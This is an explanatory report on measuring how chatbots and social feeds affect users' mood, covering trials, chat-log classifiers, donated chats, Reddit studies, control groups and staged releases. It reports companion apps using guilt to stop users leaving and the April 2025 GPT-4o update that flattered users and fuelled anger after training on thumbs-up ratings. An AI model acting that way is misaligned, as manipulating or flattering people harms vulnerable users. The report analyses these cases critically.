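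Trials can also test a single feature of a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers first had a language model play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion's reply used a tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint at something they would miss.

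The researchers then imitated these replies in controlled chats with about 3,300 American adults. In one experiment, they randomly gave 1,161 people either a reply that pressured them to stay or one that didn't. Across the experiments, the pressure increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people leave after saying goodbye, so the starting point was probably close to zero and the absolute increase may have been small.

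De Freitas and colleagues found that anger at being pressured and curiosity about what the chatbot was hinting at, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the extra engagement. This part of the finding is less secure than the rest, because the researchers randomised the chatbot's replies and not the users' emotions. Someone who takes the conversation more seriously may get angrier and write more without the anger causing the writing.

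Even so, the experiments give a clear reason not to use engagement as a measure of mood. A company that tracked only how long people stayed would count these replies as a success. It might later find otherwise, because the replies also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it.

The effect on a user's day is probably small. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real conversations and found that people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. If companions responded to 37% of those goodbyes with pressure to stay, about 4% to 9% of conversations would include it. The share would be higher for people who have long conversations, because more than half of the longest ones included a goodbye. The people most attached to a companion would therefore face the most pressure, and an average over all users would not show this.

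### Support from a partner people didn't choose

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles have chosen to, which makes it hard to know how other people would react. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a significant emotional event from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a person. The researchers then assigned each participant an AI or human partner at random, regardless of their preference. Participants knew which kind of partner they had and talked for five minutes. One experiment used ChatGPT and the other used Claude.

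People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted an AI. Earlier studies had found a clear advantage for AI (0.55 SD in one meta-analysis of short empathic replies), but in most of them people neither chose the source of the support nor knew what it was. The ratings included how much empathy people felt they had received and how much they had enjoyed the conversation. Someone can enjoy a conversation and feel no better afterwards, so these results aren't evidence of a change in mood.

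The comparison may also overstate how well the human listeners did relative to the AI. Shi and colleagues dropped conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages. Unlike a chatbot, a bored stranger may stop replying. After all exclusions, about 89% of the people assigned to an AI remained in the analysis, against about 78% of those assigned to share their experience with a human. If many of the missing human conversations failed because the listener stopped replying, including them would have made the AI look better.

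The more important result for a regulator is what happened to people's preferences. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted it. To see why this matters, write p for the share of people who prefer an AI, and τ₁ and τ₀ for the advantage of AI support among those who prefer it and those who don't. The average advantage is

p·τ₁ + (1 − p)·τ₀

Suppose τ₁ is 0.4 SD, τ₀ is zero and 30% of people prefer an AI. The average advantage is then 0.12 SD. If experience with chatbots raises that share (p) to 50%, and the people who change their preference respond like those who already preferred an AI, the average rises to 0.20 SD without any change to the chatbot. The estimate from a trial run this year may therefore be wrong next year.

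Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day, 981-person study with OpenAI, apparently the same trial as Fang's. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI for discussing personal matters, but only when the conversations turned personal. This seems at odds with the lower dependence scores in the personal group. Perhaps people can come to prefer a chatbot for certain conversations without feeling that they need it. The researchers assigned the topics but not how much people disclosed, so any evidence that disclosure contributed to the shift is observational.

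### From a few weeks to several years

The minimum use in Fang's trial was two hours and 20 minutes with ChatGPT over the month. A person who relies on a companion chatbot could spend that long with it in a day. Randomised trials mostly cover light use, because ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers assign lonely people to hours of daily conversation with a chatbot to see whether it harms them.

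The trials also include few of the people who might be most affected. If a chatbot badly harms 2% of its users, a trial of 981 people would include about 20 of them, or roughly two in each of Fang's nine groups, and those two may be among the 61% who drop out.

Short trials are even less informative about slow effects. Suppose a chatbot makes people 0.02 SD lonelier after four weeks, which none of these trials could detect. If people get used to it and the effect stops growing, it will still be 0.02 SD after two years. If the effect keeps growing at the same rate, it will be about 0.5 SD, as large as the harm to the 2% in the earlier example. A four-week trial can't distinguish between these cases. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed participants again four weeks after the final interview, which helps show whether an effect fades after the study ends, but not what another year of use would do.

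Observational studies can follow people for longer than trials can. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing and suggests that these users see less of other people. If the harm comes from this reduced contact, a trial of scattered volunteers would miss the harm to their friends.

A trial that follows volunteers for a few weeks can show whether one version of a chatbot has a quick, strong effect on people compared with another. That is enough to justify acting against guilt-inducing farewells, since their effect appears within minutes and the comparison is with the same chatbot without them. But such trials can't be used to estimate how chatbots affect a country's mood. If a chatbot lowered everyone's mood by 0.05 SD, every trial in the table above would probably report no significant effect.

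## What chatbot logs, donated chats and users' posts can show

Trials include few of the people who rely most on a chatbot, but the company that runs it has records of all of them. Outside researchers have to work with chats that some users donate and with users' public posts about their chatbots.

### Labelling conversations without reading them

Some people turn to a chatbot for emotional support or companionship, which researchers call affective use. To study it, a company has to examine some of its users' most private conversations. OpenAI had a language model label these conversations so that no employee had to read them. Phang, Lampe and colleagues labelled more than 3 million conversations this way, starting in late 2024, alongside the four-week trial with MIT (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

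For each label, software gives a language model a transcript and a question, such as whether the assistant calls the user by a pet name like "honey". The model returns yes, no or unsure. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 of these classifiers. Five check for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 check for specific behavior, such as a user expressing affection, and each runs only if the software has already found a related theme. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion. But if the first step misses a theme, the specific classifiers never run and the conversation counts as unemotional.

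The researchers stored the labels and an internal user number, but not the text. This protects users, but nobody can reread a conversation to find out why it got a surprising label. The researchers had tested each classifier on only a small set of examples.

In the trial, a conversation counted as emotional if the classifier flagged any one of its messages, so longer conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in 200 will wrongly flag about 5% of ten-message conversations and 39% of hundred-message ones, which makes people who talk for longer look more emotional. For the 3 million platform conversations, the model judged each conversation as a whole, which avoids most of this problem.

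OpenAI also showed some users a pop-up survey, which 4,076 people answered. The researchers could compare the answers with the labels for about 400 of them. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the labels reflect how people relate to the chatbot. But the survey questions were mostly about what people thought of ChatGPT, so neither the survey nor the logs measured users' mood.

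### A few users account for much of the emotion

Phang and colleagues focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode. They defined heavy users as those among the top 1,000 voice users on any day, by number of messages. About 6,000 of these users spoke mainly English. For most classifiers, most of this English-speaking group triggered them in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

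These figures don't describe the typical ChatGPT user. In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations.

A platform average can hide what happens to such a small group. Suppose 50% of conversations are emotional for 2% of users, and 0.5% are for everyone else. If all users talk equally often, 1.49% of all conversations are emotional. A new model that raised the small group's share from 50% to 60% would raise the average to 1.69%. A rise from 0.5% to 0.7% among everyone else would have about the same effect on the average but be far less worrying. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that platform averages may not reveal effects on this group. A regulator should ask how many users have mostly emotional conversations, as well as what share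 of all conversations are emotional.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time, fitting a straight line to each person's daily share of emotional conversations. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. Some lines would rise by chance, since the study included people with as few as 14 days of use. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in the person's life caused the other increases.

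### Why a cheerful ending isn't a better mood

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were affective. Most of these involved advice about relationships or personal growth. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

*People are asking AI models for life advice*, from the University of Michigan, describes a later Anthropic analysis that found about 6% of a million conversations sought personal advice. The 6% included questions about health, careers and personal finance, so it doesn't show that emotional use had doubled.

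The share of people who have affective conversations with chatbots can be much larger than the share of conversations that are affective. If each conversation independently had a 2.9% chance of being affective, about 77% of people who had 50 conversations would have at least one that was. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots.

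Anthropic's sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, so a few people didn't dominate it. But a random sample of conversations is a poor way to find heavy users. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in 50, someone who had 50 emotional conversations during the two-week sampling period would have appeared about once. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) that such users may exist.

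Anthropic also measured whether people sounded happier by the end of a conversation. A language model rated the user's first three and last three messages from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). On average, conversations about personal problems ended slightly more positively than they began. The most common result was no change, and large swings were rare. Anthropic found the lack of clear negative spirals reassuring, but cautioned that it had measured only the language people used within single conversations.

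Part of the improvement may come from how people ask for help. They usually begin by describing a problem and may end with "thanks, that's useful", whatever their mood. Anthropic mentions a version of this explanation in a footnote. Applying the same measure to conversations about spreadsheets would help show how much of the improvement this pattern explains.

The rating method can also count a worrying message as positive. Anthropic told the model to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. The analysis also left out conversations with fewer than six user messages, so it missed anyone who was upset by Claude's first reply and left.

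Even a real improvement might have happened without Claude, since people tend to look for help when they feel worst. The logs also don't show how someone felt the next morning. Anthropic could learn more by asking a random sample of users about their mood a day later, though it would still need a comparison group.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress in conversations with ChatGPT. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

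| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

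OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods and users changed. ChatGPT has since gained users and moved to newer models, so the 2025 percentages may not apply to today's users.

The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of this distress, since many of these people may have been in crisis before they opened it. A falling rate could mean that fewer users were suicidal, or that suicidal users had stopped confiding in ChatGPT because it kept referring them to a crisis line. OpenAI also reported that an update had cut undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, but that figure doesn't measure how users felt.

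### When most flags are wrong

Rare signs are hard to count because even a good classifier makes many mistakes when it checks a huge number of people. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other people it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.15% of a million users show a sign, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
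|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show the sign | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Users who don't | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true rate, and only 12% of the flags are right. If the company knows the error rates, it can recover the true rate with

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

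Here that gives (0.011335 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.15%.

The correction works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. If the company assumes 99%, it will estimate a rate of 0.26% when the real figure is 98.9%, and 0.04% when it is 99.1%. An error of 0.1 percentage points therefore moves the estimate by about 0.11 points, most of the rate the company is trying to measure. To know the specificity to within 0.1 points, people would have to check about 40,000 users who didn't show the sign.

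Checking the flags would take less work. If clinicians read 1,000 flagged cases and found that 119 were real, the company could estimate that it had correctly flagged 0.135% of users, give or take about 0.02 percentage points. It would still need to know how many cases it had missed. In the example, only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is a missed case, so checking 1,000 of them at random would probably find none. Both checks also require people to read the kind of conversation that automatic labelling is meant to keep private.

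OpenAI announced its percentages without publishing the classifiers' error rates, although it acknowledged that detecting enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. If the 0.15% is an uncorrected share of flagged users, the specificity must be at least 99.85%, because otherwise false alarms alone would exceed 0.15%. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, about two thirds of the flags would be wrong. That accuracy is harder to reach for frequent users, because each conversation is another chance for a false alarm. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 will wrongly flag about 2% of people who have 20 conversations in a week.

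Anthropic's 2.9% could be too high for the same reason. If the true rate were 1%, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% would produce that figure. Anthropic tested its labels on 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and the model's labels for the type of conversation matched people's labels 84.3% of the time. A sample of 100 is too small to reliably distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 99.9%.

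Tracking changes is easier if the classifier's error rates stay the same, because the errors mostly cancel out. In the example, a rise in the true rate from 0.15% to 0.18% would increase the share of flagged users from 1.13% to 1.16%. But a fall in specificity from 99% to 98.97% would produce the same increase. A new chatbot that writes more warmly could cause such a fall by prompting users to write more emotionally. The company would measure a rise in distress on release day, even if nobody felt worse.

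### Chats that users donate

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other invented personalities. Of these, 237 donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages, or nearly 2,000 per person. Unlike most donated feed data, a complete chat history contains everything the system showed the person, and researchers can link it to that person's answers about wellbeing.

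The share of people who used Character.AI for companionship depended on how the researchers measured it. When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% described their relationship with one in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. This last criterion is easy to meet because donors gave an average of about 20 chat sessions each. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of sessions, about 64% of people with no real companionship chats would still have at least one flagged.

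People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on wellbeing than other users (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70). The paper labels this figure as standardised, but judging by the other numbers in the same analysis, it appears to be in questionnaire points, so it shouldn't be compared with the 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook. Wellbeing was also lower when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions or chats. But people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher wellbeing in the survey-based analyses, so a regulator who looked only at total use might conclude that Character.AI was good for people.

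The 0.48 also depends on what the researchers adjusted for. It fell to 0.22 in an analysis that included the size of people's offline social networks but not how intensively they used chatbots. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and also had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues accept that companionship use might lower wellbeing or that unhappy people might seek companionship from chatbots.

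Only about a fifth of those surveyed donated chats. The analysis based on chat histories still lists all 1,131 people, so it must use a statistical model to account for those who didn't donate. The most intimate chats may be missing, as in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial.

### Reddit users who took up Replika

Researchers can also look at how people's public posts change after they start using a chatbot. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about the companion app. They collected each user's posts from the year before and the year after that user first posted in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who didn't post about AI.

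Replika users may have differed from these groups from the start, so the researchers used *matching*, which compares people who looked alike beforehand. In this invented example, many of the Replika users already sounded lonely:

| Earlier posts | Replika users | Other users | Lonely posts later, Replika users | Lonely posts later, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often lonely | 80 | 20 | 12% | 10% |
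| Rarely lonely | 20 | 80 | 3% | 2% |

Without matching, the average is 10.2% for Replika users and 3.6% for the others, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. Within the rows, the gaps are 2 points and 1 point. Their average, weighted by the number of Replika users, is 1.8 points, so most of the 6.6-point gap came from differences between the people who took up Replika and those who didn't.

Yuan and colleagues matched people on many traits, including how often they posted, which words they used and how often they sounded depressed or lonely. They combined these traits into a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that someone with those traits would be in the Replika group, and compared people with similar scores. They dropped people who had extreme scores or too few similar people to compare with, which left 1,984 Replika users.

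The largest remaining difference between the groups on any trait was 0.23 SD, down from 0.42. That is within the usual limit of 0.25, but nearly four times the effect that leaving Facebook had on mood. To remove lasting differences, the researchers also compared how much each group changed, as in the studies of Facebook's launch at colleges.

After people joined a Replika forum, the share of their posts that sounded lonely rose by 0.58 percentage points more than among people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, and by 0.44 points more than among people who didn't post about AI. The share that sounded suicidal rose by 1.39 and 0.61 points more, respectively.

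Neither matching nor comparing changes over time can account for events that don't show up in earlier posts. One person whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost a partner and then created a chatbot girlfriend with a similar personality. If that person had also begun to write sad posts on Reddit, the bereavement could have caused both the posts and the chatbot use, and someone with an identical earlier posting history might not have been bereaved.

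Another weakness is that someone may have used Replika for months before first posting about it, so part of the "before" year may already include its effects. People may also start posting when something goes wrong, such as when Replika suddenly removed its erotic roleplay feature, which upset many users.

Joining the forum could itself have changed what people wrote. The researchers collected whole posting histories, apparently including posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a natural topic. People may write about loneliness more openly among others who share it, even if they feel no lonelier. The classifiers were about 90% accurate in tests, and a 10% error rate is large compared with differences of around one percentage point or less. The study is a reason to investigate Replika more closely, but only weak evidence that it makes people lonely or suicidal.

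A different choice of posts can give much more positive results. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that many reported benefits and few reported harm. But Reddit's system gave them only the top-ranked posts, and the community has rules intended to keep it supportive. Someone who had left an AI partner and regretted the relationship would have little reason to post there, and their post would be unlikely to rank near the top. The labels were also uncertain, because a second language model agreed only moderately with the first when the researchers repeated the classification.

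### Loneliness as cause or effect

Surveys can reach people who never post or donate their chats. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The Gallup researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link.

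Suppose a survey of 1,000 young people found this:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI as a friend | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Don't | 150 | 525 | 22% |

Suppose that 325 of 1,000 people use AI for friendship, and that 150 of these users and 150 of the other 675 people are lonely. AI might have no effect on loneliness. In that case, 300 people were lonely to begin with, and half of them turned to AI, compared with a quarter of the other 700. Or people might have taken up AI for reasons unrelated to loneliness. About 72 of the users would then have been lonely anyway, and AI made another 78 lonely. AI might even have reduced loneliness, if 200 of the users were lonely at first and it helped 50 of them. Taking away everyone's AI friends would change nothing in the first case, leave 78 fewer people lonely in the second and leave 50 more people lonely in the third.

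Surveying the same people again could help show which case was true, as in the year-long study *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the study also tracked major life events, which makes it easier to check whether something like a bereavement led to both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

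## Standing control groups and staged releases

A company can learn more than it could from surveys and logs alone if it keeps a random set of users on the old version of a system. When Twitter began ranking its home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first.

### Twitter's chronological control group

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. In 2020 the two groups together had about 9.3 million daily active accounts, including nearly 2 million in the control group. The researchers counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Users with the ranked feed were 167% more likely than the control group to see tweets from Canada's Conservative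 politicians, but 43% more likely to see tweets from the Liberals. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking favoured the main party of the right over the main party of the left.

The study measured what people saw but did not measure their mood. If Twitter had also asked both groups about their mood, it would have had a randomised estimate of the effect of ranking after up to four years, compared with seven weeks in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Twitter assigned new accounts to a group on the day they were created, before ranking could influence whom they followed. Comparing people who joined in 2016 with people who joined in 2019 would also have helped show whether any effect grew with time.

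The comparison would have covered only the home feed, since software still chose the control users' trends, notifications and account suggestions. Twitter also kept changing the ranking, partly in response to differences between the two groups. A survey shown only to active users would have missed people who had left. If the ranking drove unhappy people away, the remaining users would look happier, so Twitter would have needed to email the survey to those who had left.

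Facebook has let researchers survey a control group like this, though not about mood. Since 2013 it has kept adverts out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of users, roughly 14.5 million people according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media. Or do they?* In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered users with and without adverts between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). The median user would have left for $31.04 with adverts and $31.95 without, which is not a significant difference. Adding a question about mood to such a survey would cost very little.

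### How many people a mood survey needs

If two groups of n people answer a question whose answers have an SD of 1, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the true effect d must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Rearranging d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

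n = 15.7/d²

| Effect (SD) | People needed per group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 4,400 | Leaving Facebook |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | A third of that effect |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | A harm of 0.5 SD to 2% of users, averaged over everyone |
| 0.5 | 63 | The same harm, measured only in that 2% |

The last two rows describe the same harm, so knowing whom to survey can save more than 300,000 answers. If only half of the people chosen are vulnerable, the average effect among everyone chosen is 0.25 SD, and 251 people per group are still enough. But the company has to choose whom to survey using data from before the experiment, because a new feed may turn some people into heavy users, and the heavy users in the two groups would then no longer be comparable.

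These are numbers of survey answers, and most people don't answer surveys. Of the roughly 1.2 million people who saw the invitation to the Facebook survey, 53,166 (4.3%) answered its main question. At that rate, Twitter would have had to show an invitation to about 900,000 control users to detect an effect of 0.02 SD, which was feasible. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD would have required 3.6 million, nearly twice the number of control users who used Twitter on a typical day. Surveying four people with the ranked feed for every control user would have reduced that to about 2.3 million control users, which might have been possible over several weeks.

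Non-response can also bias the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a response rate of 3.1% among users without adverts and 2.4% among users with them. If the extra respondents in the first group were 0.1 SD happier than the rest, that alone would create a difference of about 0.02 SD between the groups, however large the survey.

Non-compliance shrinks the measured effect. Twitter users with the ranked feed could switch to a chronological one on their phones, though the app switched back after a period of inactivity. If they spent a fifth of their time on the chronological feed, an effect of 0.02 SD would shrink to 0.016 SD, and each group would need about 61,000 people instead of 39,200.

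### Effects that reach the control group too

Even a perfect survey of Twitter's control group would have missed part of the effect of ranking. Suppose a ranked feed lowers a user's mood by a = 0.02 SD through the posts it selects. Suppose also that once everyone has ranked feeds, people post differently, and reading those posts lowers everyone's mood by b = 0.03 SD. Control users read them too:

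| Change in mood since before ranking (SD) | From the user's own feed | From what others post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control user | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| User with the ranked feed | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The groups differ by a, or 0.02 SD, but ranking has lowered mood by a + b, or 0.05 SD. In the earlier example of 100 million people with a 10% distress cutoff, the full effect would push about 900,000 more people into distress, but comparing the groups would give an estimate of about 360,000. Huszár and colleagues had the same problem in their study of political tweets, and say they probably underestimated the effect of ranking.

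In a November 2026 commentary (*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*), Clementson argues that b is real, at least for misinformation. Ranking gives some posts a larger audience, people learn what spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. The same could happen with angry or boastful posts. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large b is. The experiment Northwestern described found only modest effects on people's behaviour, which is some evidence against a large b within two months, though people may need longer to learn what gets attention.

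### Randomising whole communities

To capture the effect that users have on each other's mood, researchers can give the new system to some whole communities and not to others, so that most of a user's friends have the same version. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) reports simulations in which this method estimated the effect of giving everyone the system more accurately than randomising individuals did.

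*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software that Facebook built for such experiments. The software groups users who interact often, then randomises some groups as a whole and other users individually. If the two methods give different results, people are probably affecting one another. In one test, Facebook changed the buttons for replying to Stories, which are short posts that people view one at a time. The share of Story creators who got any response fell by 0.91% when Facebook randomised groups, but barely changed (−0.05%) when it randomised individual viewers, because creators then heard from viewers with both versions of the buttons.

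Real communities overlap, so this still captures only part of b. In the Stories test, about 40% of interactions took place within groups. If b depends on the share of a person's contacts who have the new system, an experiment with the same overlap would measure a + 0.4b, or 0.032 SD in the example. That is closer to 0.05 than 0.02 is, but still too low. Someone who posts for a national audience will also adapt to the ranking most of their readers have, whichever one their own community was assigned.

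The other cost is precision. People in the same community have similar moods for many reasons, so 1,000 neighbours provide less information than 1,000 scattered strangers. The number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each community and ρ is the correlation between the moods of two of its members. With communities of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting 0.032 SD would then take about 169,000 people per group instead of 15,300.

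A second Facebook test shows how much precision can be lost by randomising areas instead of individual users. The company promoted job adverts that had few applicants and counted applications to jobs that had none. The estimated increase was 71.8% (±5.1 points) when it randomised individual users and 49.7% (±17.8 points) when it randomised commuting areas. Matching the precision of the first estimate would take about twelve times as many areas, and there are fewer than 20,000 in the world. The first estimate was too high because treated users applied to jobs that control users would otherwise have been the first to apply for. Karrer and colleagues think many product changes don't need experiments that randomise groups of users, but a company can't know which ones do without running some.

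### When some of the accounts are AI

Experiments on a feed become harder to interpret when AI runs some of the accounts. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) describes a simulated dating forum in which a language model played 100 humans and 100 bots posing as humans. Adding a romantic success story to the feed increased engagement by 0.505 actions per round among the "humans" and reduced it by 0.418 among the bots. The average across all users rose by only 0.043, so a company that couldn't tell humans from bots would have concluded that the story did almost nothing.

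Their method needs only an estimated probability that each account is human. It compares groups of accounts with different proportions of likely humans and different exposure to the story, and estimates how the humans responded. In the simulation, the estimate was close to correct. But the researchers had instructed the "humans" to find success stories inspiring and the bots to find them naive, so the simulation doesn't show that real responses would cancel out. Mood surveys avoid part of the problem if bots don't answer them. The bots' posts can still affect people's moods, and so form part of b.

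Researchers can also vary the number of AI accounts directly. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) set up 24 online rooms of 20 players each, who chose between roads. Each room had 5, 10 or 15 AI players, and the people knew that some players were AI but not which ones. A similar experiment could put people in small feeds with different shares of AI accounts and ask how they felt. It would need many more than 24 feeds, because everyone in a feed shares the same conversation. Researchers should also fill the feeds in random order. In the road experiment, rooms with more humans filled first, so when people joined could explain some of the differences.

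### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot answers each user separately, so comparing individual users should capture more of a chatbot's effect than of a feed's. But the company also has to measure the right outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users. They liked it, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

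The update had made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good individually, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

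Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, and compared users' ratings and usage between the old and new versions. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong.

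Users' ratings were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had also used ratings to train it. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups will tend to get more of them in a test, whether or not it is good for people. Each rating also records a reaction to only one reply. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledges that it focused too much on short-term feedback and says it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, but a person could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with their worst thoughts about themselves.

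OpenAI withdrew the update because of what the model wrote, and published no measure of how users felt. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the update changed people's moods, because almost everyone got it within two days, leaving no comparison group. OpenAI was right not to wait for such evidence, since the problem was clear from reading the replies. A mood survey would be more useful for a change whose replies look harmless.

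### Adding mood questions to a staged release

OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers are probably more enthusiastic than other users, so their opinions are a poor guide to everyone's mood. Their answers would be more useful if OpenAI gave the update to a random half of the volunteers and asked both halves how they felt.

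A better test would randomise the order in which all users get an update. Suppose a company gives it to a million random users and makes another million wait four weeks. Before the release, and again one and four weeks after it, the company asks both groups how they felt over the past day. It sends the question by phone at a random time instead of at the end of a chat, so people who have stopped using the chatbot can answer too. If 4.3% of each group answered, as in the Facebook survey, the company could detect a change of about 0.019 SD. Each group would equal 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

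The company should decide in advance how large a fall in mood would stop the release and which vulnerable groups to examine separately. Otherwise good ratings may outweigh a worrying mood result, as they outweighed the experts' doubts in April 2025.

Four weeks is too short to find slow effects. *Better Feeds*, a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes that platforms continuously run control groups for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let independent auditors check them. A chatbot's control group would go without several updates in that time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a year-long comparison would estimate their combined effect but not the effect of each one. The company would need both a long-term control group and a short delay of each update for some users. It would also have to give the control group urgent safety fixes,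 so that group's version would not stay completely unchanged.

The State of Minnesota's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) require platforms to describe all product experiments on 1,000 or more users, but a platform could comply without asking users how they felt. The results it must report concern whether people saw content that they considered low quality, that went against their stated preferences or that broke the platform's rules.

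### Testing people who haven't agreed

Twitter didn't ask the control users, who went without ranking, or the other users whether they wanted it. Depending on whether ranking lowers or improves mood, Twitter either spared the control users harm or withheld a benefit from them for years.

The best defence of testing systems on people without their consent is that companies would usually otherwise release them to everyone, also without consent. A staged release exposes fewer people to the same risk and gives the company a chance to stop. This defence applies only to changes the company already intends to make, so it doesn't cover making a feed gloomier just to see what happens, which is closer to what upset people about Facebook's 2012 experiment.

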